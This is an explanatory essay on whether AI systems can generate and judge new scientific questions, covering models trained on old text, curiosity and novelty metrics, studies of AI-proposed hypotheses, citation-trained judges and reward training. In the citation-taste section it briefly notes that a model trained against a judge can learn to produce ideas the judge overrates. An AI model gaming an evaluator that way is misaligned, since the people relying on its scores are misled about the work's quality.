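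The probability of a whole question is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a question of 30 tokens:

- if each token has a probability of 0.1, the question has a probability of 0.1^30 = 10^−30;
- if each has a probability of 0.5, it has a probability of 0.5^30, or about 10^−9.

In the second case the model would write the question about once in a billion attempts, which would cost roughly $32,000 at one dollar per million tokens. The first case would cost about 3 × 10^25 dollars, hundreds of billions of times what the world economy produces in a year. Its probability of 10^−30 is also close to 2^−100, the weight of Levin's hopeless 100-bit program. Many wordings can express the same question, but even a million equally likely wordings would raise the probability in the first case only to 10^−24.

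The practical issue is therefore how to make the tokens more probable. Choosing tokens more randomly is a poor solution because it also makes nonsense more likely. Better training can help, and so can the text already in the model's context. A question about why light's speed never seems to vary is much more likely after a description of Michelson and Morley's result than after a recipe.

A model can also write some of this text itself. If r stands for a piece of reasoning that it might write first, the probability of a question q is

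P(q) = Σ P(r) × P(q | r)

where the sum runs over all such pieces of reasoning. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a helpful line of thought, and one in 1,000 of those leads to the question. The question then has a probability of at least one in a million, even if the model would almost never have asked it straight away.

It helps even more to be able to tell good intermediate steps from bad ones. Three steps that each succeed once in 1,000 attempts need about a billion attempts if the searcher can check only the final result, but about 3,000 if the searcher can check each step before going on. The display gave this advantage on the lock with 40 switches. For the same reason, a demonstration that a model can reach an idea may prove little if a person chose the text that made the idea probable, because that person may have done most of the searching.

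### Models trained only on old text

To test whether a model can reach ideas that its training text does not contain, researchers can train it only on text that predates a known discovery. For example, they could describe the physics of the day to a model trained on nothing written after 1904 and see whether it arrives at special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. Hassabis proposed a version with general relativity and a 1911 cutoff at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Several teams have now built models with such cutoffs.

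The researchers had to train these models from scratch, because a prompt cannot remove Einstein's work from an ordinary model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it learned later. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), models told to write as people of the past sometimes broke character by stating that they were not familiar with something "as of 1914". Such disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of the texts, depending on the model. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, instead rewrites famous discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, but a model that was trained on the solution may still recognise the puzzle.

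Even old text is hard to keep free of later material, because libraries add stamps, catalogue notes and modern introductions to the books they scan. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the words "Digitized by Google". The largest of these models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Yet *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) shows that it can name the US president of 1936 and some of the laws he signed.

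Michael Hla, an independent researcher, ran the experiment closest to the thought experiment. Hla trained GPT-1900, or Machina Mirabilis, on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and then on physics texts. According to the model's description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla then used reinforcement learning to make the model reason about observations that the physics of its time could not explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

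A Chinese newspaper article, 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), summarises a report in *Nature*. Hla wanted the model to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, and even gave it the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model mostly failed, often imitating the language of old physics books without following the physics. It came closest on the photoelectric effect, suggesting that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is not far from Einstein's idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop the suggestion.

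How much this failure shows depends on how capable the model was. Luo and colleagues tested several such models on multiple-choice science questions from school exams, most of which have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. These are the scores before any training to follow instructions:

| Model | Training text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
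| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than chance on harder school questions was unlikely to discover relativity, regardless of what machines in general can do.

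The training text is also a poor match for Einstein's reading, because much of what he read was in German and these models learned mainly from English. Books make up more than 99% of the text that Luo and colleagues collected for TypewriterLM, and Royal Society papers only 0.13%. The cutoff date also matters, because Lorentz published almost the same equations as Einstein in 1904. Those equations could be in the training text of a model with a cutoff at the end of that year, but not in GPT-1900's. Zahavy points out that earlier physicists had treated the altered time in such equations as fictitious, and that Einstein's radical step was to say that it was simply time. A test with a cutoff just before 1905 would therefore mainly measure whether a model could find a new interpretation of existing equations.

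Larger models would make a fairer test, but old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That model would be far less capable than the systems that now solve famous mathematical problems. The team's current model can already do a little beyond what its training text covered. After seeing examples of programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, it sometimes wrote correct short ones. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples.

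A pass-or-fail test also wastes information, since these models give every sentence a probability. Luo and colleagues measured their model's surprisal, which is higher for less probable text, on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Surprisal, in bits per byte of text, was higher for events after the model's cutoff, while a modern model's stayed roughly level. An increase of 0.1 bits per byte adds 10 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, which makes the sentence about 1,000 times less probable. Researchers could use the same measure to test whether a sentence such as "light has the same speed for every observer" becomes more probable, and by how much, when the model is first given text about Michelson and Morley, even if the model is still far from proposing the idea.

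Before general relativity, Newton's theory was so accurate that its few errors gave little sign that it needed replacing. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity acts on. Zahavy thinks a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not invent them, because Einstein reached them by imagining physical experience. He therefore proposes giving AI a simulated world in which to try things out.

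Zahavy did not run an experiment, and one of his own examples weakens the claim that words could not have been enough. Einstein's "happiest thought" was that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Every word in that sentence was available in 1900, so a model trained on text from the time would give it some probability. Imagining the fall may have made the thought likely for Einstein, and a simulated world might do the same for a machine. But a model might also reach the thought in another way, and nobody has shown that it cannot.

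There is better evidence that models can predict well without finding the law behind the data. In an experiment that both Zahavy and 张 describe, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. When they examined what it had learned about gravity, they found different laws for different solar systems, all of them wrong. Training had rewarded the model for accurate predictions, not for finding a single simple law like those BACON looked for.

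### Whether people escape the same limit

People also start with a finite vocabulary and a limited stock of ideas, yet they discover things, so a limited starting point cannot by itself stop machines from doing the same. This reply holds only if machines, like people, can extend what they start with.

An argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *The Language of Thought* (1975) suggests that the two are hard to distinguish. Fodor reasoned that people learn a new concept by guessing what it means and testing the guess, but that they can only make the guess using concepts they already have. So nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts could not already express. If the argument is sound, this limit applies to children and physicists as much as to computers. Many philosophers instead take it as a sign that learning must involve more than testing guesses.

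*The Origin of Concepts* (2009), by the psychologist Susan Carey, offers one account of what else is involved. Small children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what the words mean. At first the words have only an order, which the children later connect to the sizes of groups. Similarly, in physics, Lorentz had a symbol for the altered time and rules for calculating with it before anyone took it to be the time that clocks show.

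Nothing in this process obviously requires a human. A language model can define a new word or symbol and then use it, and it can combine its tokens to spell words that do not exist yet. If someone connects it to instruments, it can also receive information from outside its text. It could then get a new idea from an unexpected result, as many of the students with the toy tank did.

Keeping a new concept is harder for current models. When a scientist has a useful idea, it changes how they think about later problems, and others learn it. A model whose training has ended can use a new concept only while the definition is in the text it is reading. It can store notes and reread them, which may be enough to retain a definition but is less likely to produce the kind of familiarity that Einstein had with moving clocks. Retraining the model on the notes would be closer to what people do.

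There are signs that machines can make at least small extensions. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Mullainathan considers this a real conceptual advance, because the system introduced some new abstractions on a small scale rather than just trying every possibility. Mullainathan adds that the system combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which he sees as different from Einstein's breakthrough. The difference may be one of degree, since Einstein also built on Lorentz's equations and Mach's criticism of Newton, but no machine has yet made an extension as large as relativity.

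## What makes a question worth asking, and can a machine tell?

A machine that can generate new questions still has to choose which ones to pursue. Scientists call the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth the effort *research taste*. A program needs something it can calculate, even though a person can have taste without being able to explain it. Researchers have proposed several formulas, and more recently have tried to teach machines the judgement of scientists directly.

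### How much a test should reveal

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty. If the possible hypotheses have probabilities p, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The *expected information gain* of a test is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

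With four equally likely hypotheses, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A test that splits them into two pairs always leaves two hypotheses, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it gains 1 bit. A test that separates one hypothesis from the other three identifies the correct one a quarter of the time. Otherwise it leaves three hypotheses, or 1.58 bits. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so this test gains only 0.81 bits.

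The formula works well for choosing between tests once the hypotheses are listed, but it doesn't count the value of a test that reveals a hypothesis missing from the list. Many of the students with the toy tank discovered its rule by running programs just to see what would happen. A machine whose list contained only the students' first guesses would have scored those programs by how well they separated one wrong answer from another. Adding a catch-all hypothesis does not help much because nobody can say how probable it makes each result, which is also a problem for Bayes's rule.

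Expected information gain also does not measure a question's importance. Finding out whether a coin in a closed drawer lies heads up yields 1 bit, and so does finding out whether there is life on Mars, for someone who thinks the two answers are equally likely.

One remedy is to value information by the decisions it improves, as the engineer Ronald Howard proposed in 1966. Suppose an old drug helps 50 patients in 100, and a new one is equally likely to help 40 or 70. Without a trial, doctors should choose the new drug, which helps 55 on average. If a trial reveals which, they can choose the better drug and help 60 on average, so the trial is worth five patients in every 100. If the new drug were instead equally likely to help 55 or 70, the trial would still yield 1 bit of information but would be worth nothing to these doctors, who would prescribe the new drug whatever the result.

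This works for drug trials, where people know what decision they face and what they care about. Nobody in 1905 could have listed the decisions that relativity would affect, which now include how to correct the clocks on navigation satellites.

### Rewarding a machine for learning

A machine could also look for questions without a list of hypotheses, by going wherever its predictions fail. But random noise is always surprising. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for surprise and put it in a simulated maze with a television, whose channel it could change at random. The television made the agent much slower at learning to get through the maze.

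Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since about 1990, avoids this by rewarding improvement instead of surprise. A learner that finds a pattern in its data can store the same data in fewer bits, and the saving is its reward:

compression progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Ten thousand random digits take about 33,200 bits to store, however long the learner studies them, so it makes no progress in compressing them. It also makes no progress on a row of 10,000 zeros if it already knows how to compress it. The first 10,000 digits of pi initially look random, but a learner that works out how to calculate them can replace them with a short program. If that program takes 1,000 bits, the progress is about 32,200 bits.

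The measure therefore favours things that are neither already understood nor impossible to learn, which fits a good deal of scientific curiosity. But the size of the saving depends on how much data the pattern covers, not on how much anyone cares about it, so a learner could get a large reward from a million photographs of the same wallpaper. The reward also arrives only after the learning, so a machine choosing a question has to guess where it will make progress. If it bases that guess on recent progress, it will tend to stay in areas where it is already learning.

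A machine may also rediscover what others already know. Takagi (2023), in *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research*, points out that research seeks what is unknown to a society, not just to the researcher. A machine that copied human methods of inquiry might only fill gaps in its own knowledge. This is less of a problem for language models than for a learner that starts from nothing, because they are trained on much of the literature, but they still need to check whether someone has already answered a question.

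### Dropping the goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the objective altogether. Their *novelty search* (2011) rewards a candidate for behaving differently from those that came before it. If d₁ to dₖ are its distances from its k nearest neighbours among earlier and current candidates, then

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

They tried this on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, the search kept running into the dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 attempts. When they rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new, it succeeded in 39 of 40. The route to the exit first led away from it, so distance from the exit, the obvious measure of progress, was misleading.

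Scientific progress can be like this too. Someone who wanted faster computers in 1850 would have had little reason to study the electrical properties of crystals, yet modern chips depend on them.

But the maze had walls, so a robot that kept going to new places would eventually have nowhere new left to go but the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could wander away indefinitely and the method usually failed. The space of research questions is similarly unbounded, because someone could always study the effect of one more food on one more sport, and each study would be new. People also had to choose what "different" meant. In the maze they could compare where robots stopped, but nobody has an equally natural measure of distance between research questions.

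### Asking a language model what is interesting

Lehman and Stanley later worked with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune on OMNI (2023), which gets its standard from a language model. They were interested in *open-ended search*, which has no fixed target and aims to keep producing new and worthwhile things. OMNI chooses training tasks for an agent in a simulated world. It starts with tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, since the agent is learning something there. But in a game, an agent can make progress on endless variations of one task, such as collecting two pieces of wood and then three.

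OMNI therefore tells a language model which tasks the agent can already do, and asks which of the others would be interesting. The agent then practises the dull ones less often. Agents trained this way learned more of the interesting tasks than agents that chose tasks by learning progress alone. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise trivial variations, but weak evidence about research, because the designers had added many of the dull tasks themselves and most people would agree they were dull.

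Mathematicians also rely on judgement when they choose problems. A call for open problems on 3Blue1Brown, the website of a popular mathematics channel, counts a problem as interesting if an ordinary specialist journal, or a better one, would publish the solution, and if the solution has a fair chance of leading to new mathematics. Both conditions require predicting what other mathematicians will do. According to *About FrontierMath*, the research group Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions, especially those of its editorial board, to sort the unsolved problems in one of its tests by significance.

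### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own work

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether AI's ideas appeal to scientists. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication), mostly in biology and medicine. An AI model extracted from each preprint the puzzle it addressed, some background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers removed background that revealed the hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the same puzzles.

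Each participating author received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them in future work. Of about 112,000 scientists invited, 6,749 participated, and 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The response rate was 6%, though respondents did not differ noticeably from the other scientists invited in age, productivity, citations or earlier involvement with AI.

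People had already posed the puzzles, so the study tested whether models could propose good answers, not whether they could find good questions. The authors knew that the hypotheses came from AI and did not rate human hypotheses for comparison, so we can't tell from the ratings whether AI's hypotheses were better or worse than people's. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1, are also considerably weaker than those of late 2026.

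The study compared the range of human and machine ideas without relying on ratings. It used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Models that answered without a separate reasoning stage kept proposing similar hypotheses, while those that reasoned first proposed hypotheses about as varied as the human authors'. This is evidence against the idea that language models can only propose a narrow range of hypotheses. The measure is crude, however, because two hypotheses about the same protein can be close together even if they propose different mechanisms.

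All 26 models rarely proposed that an expected effect was absent (a *null hypothesis*). Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null hypothesis, no model did. Giving the models more of the paper, or access to the web, did not close the gap. Null hypotheses can matter a great deal. Michelson and Morley's failure to find the effect of the ether, for example, later helped to make relativity convincing.

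Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned this habit from the literature, because scientists publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Training models to please people might also contribute, but models without that training did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Some of the human advantage may come from preliminary results and failed experiments that authors knew about but never wrote down.

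The same pattern may be spreading to published work. In nearly 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with a null statement had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The abstracts don't show who used AI, so something else may have caused the fall. AI polishing alone does not seem to explain it, because having a model polish 100,000 older abstracts did not change the proportion of null statements.

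The scientists preferred safe ideas as well. When the same scientist rated a hypothesis one point higher for probability, they were on average 0.31 points more willing to pursue it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even when they rated them as highly as their junior colleagues did. But the difference between the least and most cited scientists was only about 0.16 points on the nine-point scale.

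### Whether a model can predict the ratings

If a model could judge ideas as scientists do, it could filter its own proposals. Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions and rating scale that the human authors received. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human authors' ratings never exceeded 0.35 on any scale, so the models' ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the human authors' ratings.

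The models gave almost everything a moderately good score, whereas the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use the whole scale made little difference. When two of the models rated both the AI's hypotheses and the authors' own, they scored the AI's higher for novelty, by 7.30 to 6.20 in one case and 6.67 to 4.36 in the other. The scientists' ratings do not support that preference.

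This makes it hard to interpret studies in which AI judges AI. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a coding agent choose its own questions, and two newer models rated them 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5. Those scores might mean that the questions were fairly good, or only that the models rarely give low marks. A more informative result is that in 19 of 20 reviews, the models judged the main answer to be partly predictable from the study's design. A question with a predictable answer has low expected information gain. If someone is already 90% sure of a yes-or-no answer, even a perfect test is expected to provide only 0.47 bits.

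Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' preferences. It gives each hypothesis a score r, and training adjusts the scores to fit a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(scientist prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The researchers then tested models on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The table shows how often each model picked the higher-rated one.

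| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each hypothesis separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| The same model, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Skywork, a leading general-purpose model of human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings, tested in biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on social scientists' ratings, tested in social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

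Some scores are below 50% because a judge that gives both hypotheses the same mark gets the pair wrong. Asking the models to compare the two directly avoids this, but their choices then changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning. Simple measures of novelty, such as a hypothesis's distance from the background text, also did little better than chance. This suggests that novelty search may not work well for research ideas, at least with those measures of distance.

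On average, the trained models did about 14 percentage points better than the strongest alternatives that scored hypotheses separately. So a machine can learn patterns in scientists' preferences, even if scientists find those patterns hard to put into words. Models trained only on novelty did slightly worse than chance at predicting feasibility, which suggests that a single "quality" score would hide a conflict between the two.

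The trained models also scored above the 61% agreement that Bao and colleagues found between independent reviewers of conference papers. This does not show that the models have better taste than a scientist, because the reviewers were judging whole papers, a different task, and had no training in predicting one another.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

When raters do not know whether an idea came from a person or a machine, they have often preferred the machine's. According to Florida Tech, in 2024 Sachin Banker and colleagues trained the language model GPT-3 on more than 100,000 summaries of psychology articles and asked experts to rate its research questions and human ones blind. The experts gave both similar marks for clarity, originality and impact. Ideas from the newer GPT-4 did better than the human ones.

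The news summary *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a study from the same year in machine learning, the researchers' own field. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared proposals by human researchers with those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. Forty-nine experts wrote ideas, and 79 reviewed both sets blind. On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, though reviewers considered the AI's slightly less feasible. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

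In 2025 Si and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted how the ideas would fare once carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either the AI or a human, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Reviewers then judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

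This is one small experiment with a model from 2024, and later models may choose better. The lasting lesson is that experts could not tell from a one- or two-page proposal which source would lead to better papers, probably because a proposal can sound original without mentioning the practical problems that will spoil it. Even the final scores were opinions about short papers and did not measure whether anybody later built on them.

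*After42* (2026), by Fan Nie, Zihao Wang and colleagues, directly studies whether a system of AI agents can come up with questions that interest experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics. Fujimura describes the study's aim but not its results. Earlier that year, the mathematician Martin Hairer said in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a "genuinely new idea and/or concept". Two months later an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture, but a person had asked the question.

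### Learning taste from citations

Citations show what scientists used, not only what they said they liked. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's impact as the total citations it is expected to receive over all future years. It quotes the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and treats citations as that verdict.

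Researchers made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The researchers trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked that paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

Their largest Qwen3 model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training, slightly above the 81.6% scored by GPT-5.4, a much more capable model. The trained Qwen3 model scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, after the period it had trained on. This matters because a model might remember which older papers became famous.

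These scores are much higher than the 62% to 69% in Bao and colleagues' study, but Tong and colleagues set an easier task. They chose pairs with a clear difference in citations, and their model read abstracts of finished papers, which usually report findings that someone choosing a question does not yet have. "Is there a planet beyond Uranus?" would look like an excellent question in an abstract that announced the discovery of Neptune, but a poor one in an abstract that reported a ten-year search that found nothing.

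Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose ideas. Given a paper, this model writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each with all the others. An idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so an idea that beats five of seven others gets 5/7. After training, the model's ideas beat those of the original model in most comparisons. But these comparisons again relied on predicted impact, since nobody had published the ideas and waited for citations. A model trained against a judge can also learn to write ideas that the judge overrates, just as a search for the highest simulated score finds materials that the simulation overrates.

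### Worth, or agreement with current opinion

When two reviewers prefer the same paper, they may both have recognised its worth, or they may share a prejudice. The 61% agreement between conference reviewers limits how good they can be. Suppose that one paper in each pair really is better, and that each reviewer independently identifies it with probability q. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

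q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61

This gives q ≈ 0.73, so each reviewer would be right about 73% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would tend to cancel out, and the majority of five such reviewers would be right about 88% of the time. But reviewers could also agree 61% of the time only because they liked the same fashionable topics. Their shared errors would not cancel out, and adding more reviewers would only measure the fashion more precisely. The lock's display that always counted one wrong switch as right had the same fault.

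Bao and colleagues' results suggest that at least part of the agreement is of this kind, since scientists preferred hypotheses like their own. Some automatic measures build in the same preference. *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (2024) scores a model's ideas by how well they match those the papers' authors proposed, so a model would lose marks for a better idea that none of them had considered.

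Citations can take decades to reflect a paper's worth. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. Tong and colleagues' definition counts all future citations, so Mendel would eventually get credit. A model trained on the citations available in 1890 would have learned that such work had little impact.

One could test for this by training a judge on old papers and ratings and checking its choices against what happened over the next 50 years, but the record would cover only questions that somebody pursued. If a good question attracted no funding in 1970 and nobody studied it, no result shows that the funders were wrong, and a judge trained on the record would tend to repeat their mistake.

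*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) is more hopeful that AI can escape such habits. It argues that science can get stuck with the frameworks it happened to adopt, and that AI lacks some of the human tendencies that keep science stuck. For example, a machine could try old mathematical methods on current problems far more thoroughly than any person. The argument seems plausible for generating candidates, and reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as people's. It is less plausible for choosing between candidates if the machine learned from current opinion how to choose.

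*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) proposes training a judge on one person's views, which could preserve some disagreement. A field might then use many artificial judges with different tastes and fund some questions that not all of them like. Nobody could tell in advance which judge was right, but the same is true of human scientists, who have never had a proven method for choosing questions.

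Scientists revise their standards when a neglected idea succeeds or a popular one fails. Bao and colleagues think that a model can learn a field's current taste, but that automating how that taste changes will be harder. People may also become worse at revising their standards. According to *Research with AI Agents* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao warns that AI is flattening the "difficulty profile" of fields. If a prompt can answer both easy and hard questions, researchers lose their sense of which ones are hard and which could lead to further discoveries, and the few far-reaching questions become harder to spot. The ratings and citations used to train AI judges would then come from people with less of the experience that made their judgement worth copying.

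## What AI systems achieve when people supply the question

When a person has already chosen the question, an AI system doesn't have to judge which questions are worth asking, but it still has to find the answer. In 2026, AI systems found answers to several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. How these results bear on the argument against automation depends on how the systems searched and how much people had settled before the search began.

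### Proposing, scoring and repeating

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in May 2025, shows the basic method. People give it a working but mediocre program and an evaluator. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It takes a high-scoring program from its collection, with a few others for variety, and shows them to a language model together with their scores.
2. The model suggests changes to the code.
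3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The best new programs go into the collection, where they can seed later rounds.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Gómez-Serrano says that an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. But the problems came from several areas of mathematics, and few people are experts in all of them. AlphaEvolve also did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and the mathematicians don't know why.

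The method needs a clear score, and it tends to produce discoveries that are not useful elsewhere, according to Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. For example, a slightly better arrangement of points may break a record without teaching anyone anything about the next problem.

Searches of this kind depend on repetition. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

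1 − (1 − p)^n

Making 10,000 attempts gives about a 99.995% chance of at least one success if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, but only about a 1% chance if one in a million does.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, though. Suppose a model succeeds in one in 1,000 attempts across a large set of problems. If it has that chance on every problem, 10,000 attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. But if it always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the others, repeated attempts would not solve any more problems.

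The checker must also accept wrong answers less often than the model produces right ones, or most of the answers it accepts will be wrong. This is a problem for the simulations that filter candidates for a laboratory, but not for a proof checker.

Agents working together can do better than the same number of separate attempts because they can share partial results. If one agent proves a useful intermediate statement, the others don't have to find it again.

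### Training on verifiable rewards

AlphaEvolve's search improves the programs without changing the language model that writes them. Training on *verifiable rewards* does change the model. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer is known, and an automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common version of the method then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

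advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this is most likely on the hardest problems, where the model most needs to learn something new. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of its groups of eight will contain a success.

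### Does this training extend what a model can reach?

The most influential sceptical answer came from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after this training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

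An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model has lost its rare successes on problem B.

Yue and colleagues also read the untrained models' reasoning in their rare successes on the hardest problems, to check whether they had guessed the answers. For most of the problems, at least one solution was sound. The untrained models also already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did widen the range of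 solutions it could produce.

Such experiments are difficult to interpret partly because nobody knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, therefore trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic problems that took two to ten operations to solve. Reward training on problems of similar difficulty improved only the success rate per attempt. Training on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, enabled the models to solve more problems within 128 attempts, including some with 15 to 20 operations, but training on much harder problems did not help.

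This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which the original training probably covered well. Reward training seems to extend a model's abilities only where the model already succeeds occasionally.

Other experiments examined how models learn to combine skills. In Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and calculations with unfamiliar structures. But *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that could do every part of a problem separately and still learned nothing from reward training on problems with three to five parts. When the researchers first showed it two-part examples, it learned to solve the longer problems.

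*Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports the same pattern in three small language models. Mastering every part was not enough if the model never produced a complete solution for the training to reward.

Cai and colleagues tried to get round this with help from a teacher. They found problems that a model could barely solve, or narrowly failed to solve, in 256 attempts, and gave the model the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before each round of reward training. After three rounds, the share of problems the models solved within 256 attempts had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. No teacher knows the solution to an open research problem, though a worked solution to an easier problem might serve the same purpose.

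Training can change a model surprisingly little. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose success rate on hard competition problems training had raised from 10% to 19.3%. They had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the untrained model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. The combination of the two models also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone.

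Training that only makes known steps likelier can still put a new proof within reach, just as likelier tokens can bring a new question within reach. If a model takes each of 50 steps correctly with a probability of 10%, it will find the proof about once in 10^50 attempts. At 90% per step, it will find it about once in 200. Yue and colleagues found that the trained models they tested had not gained this kind of reach on the problems they used.

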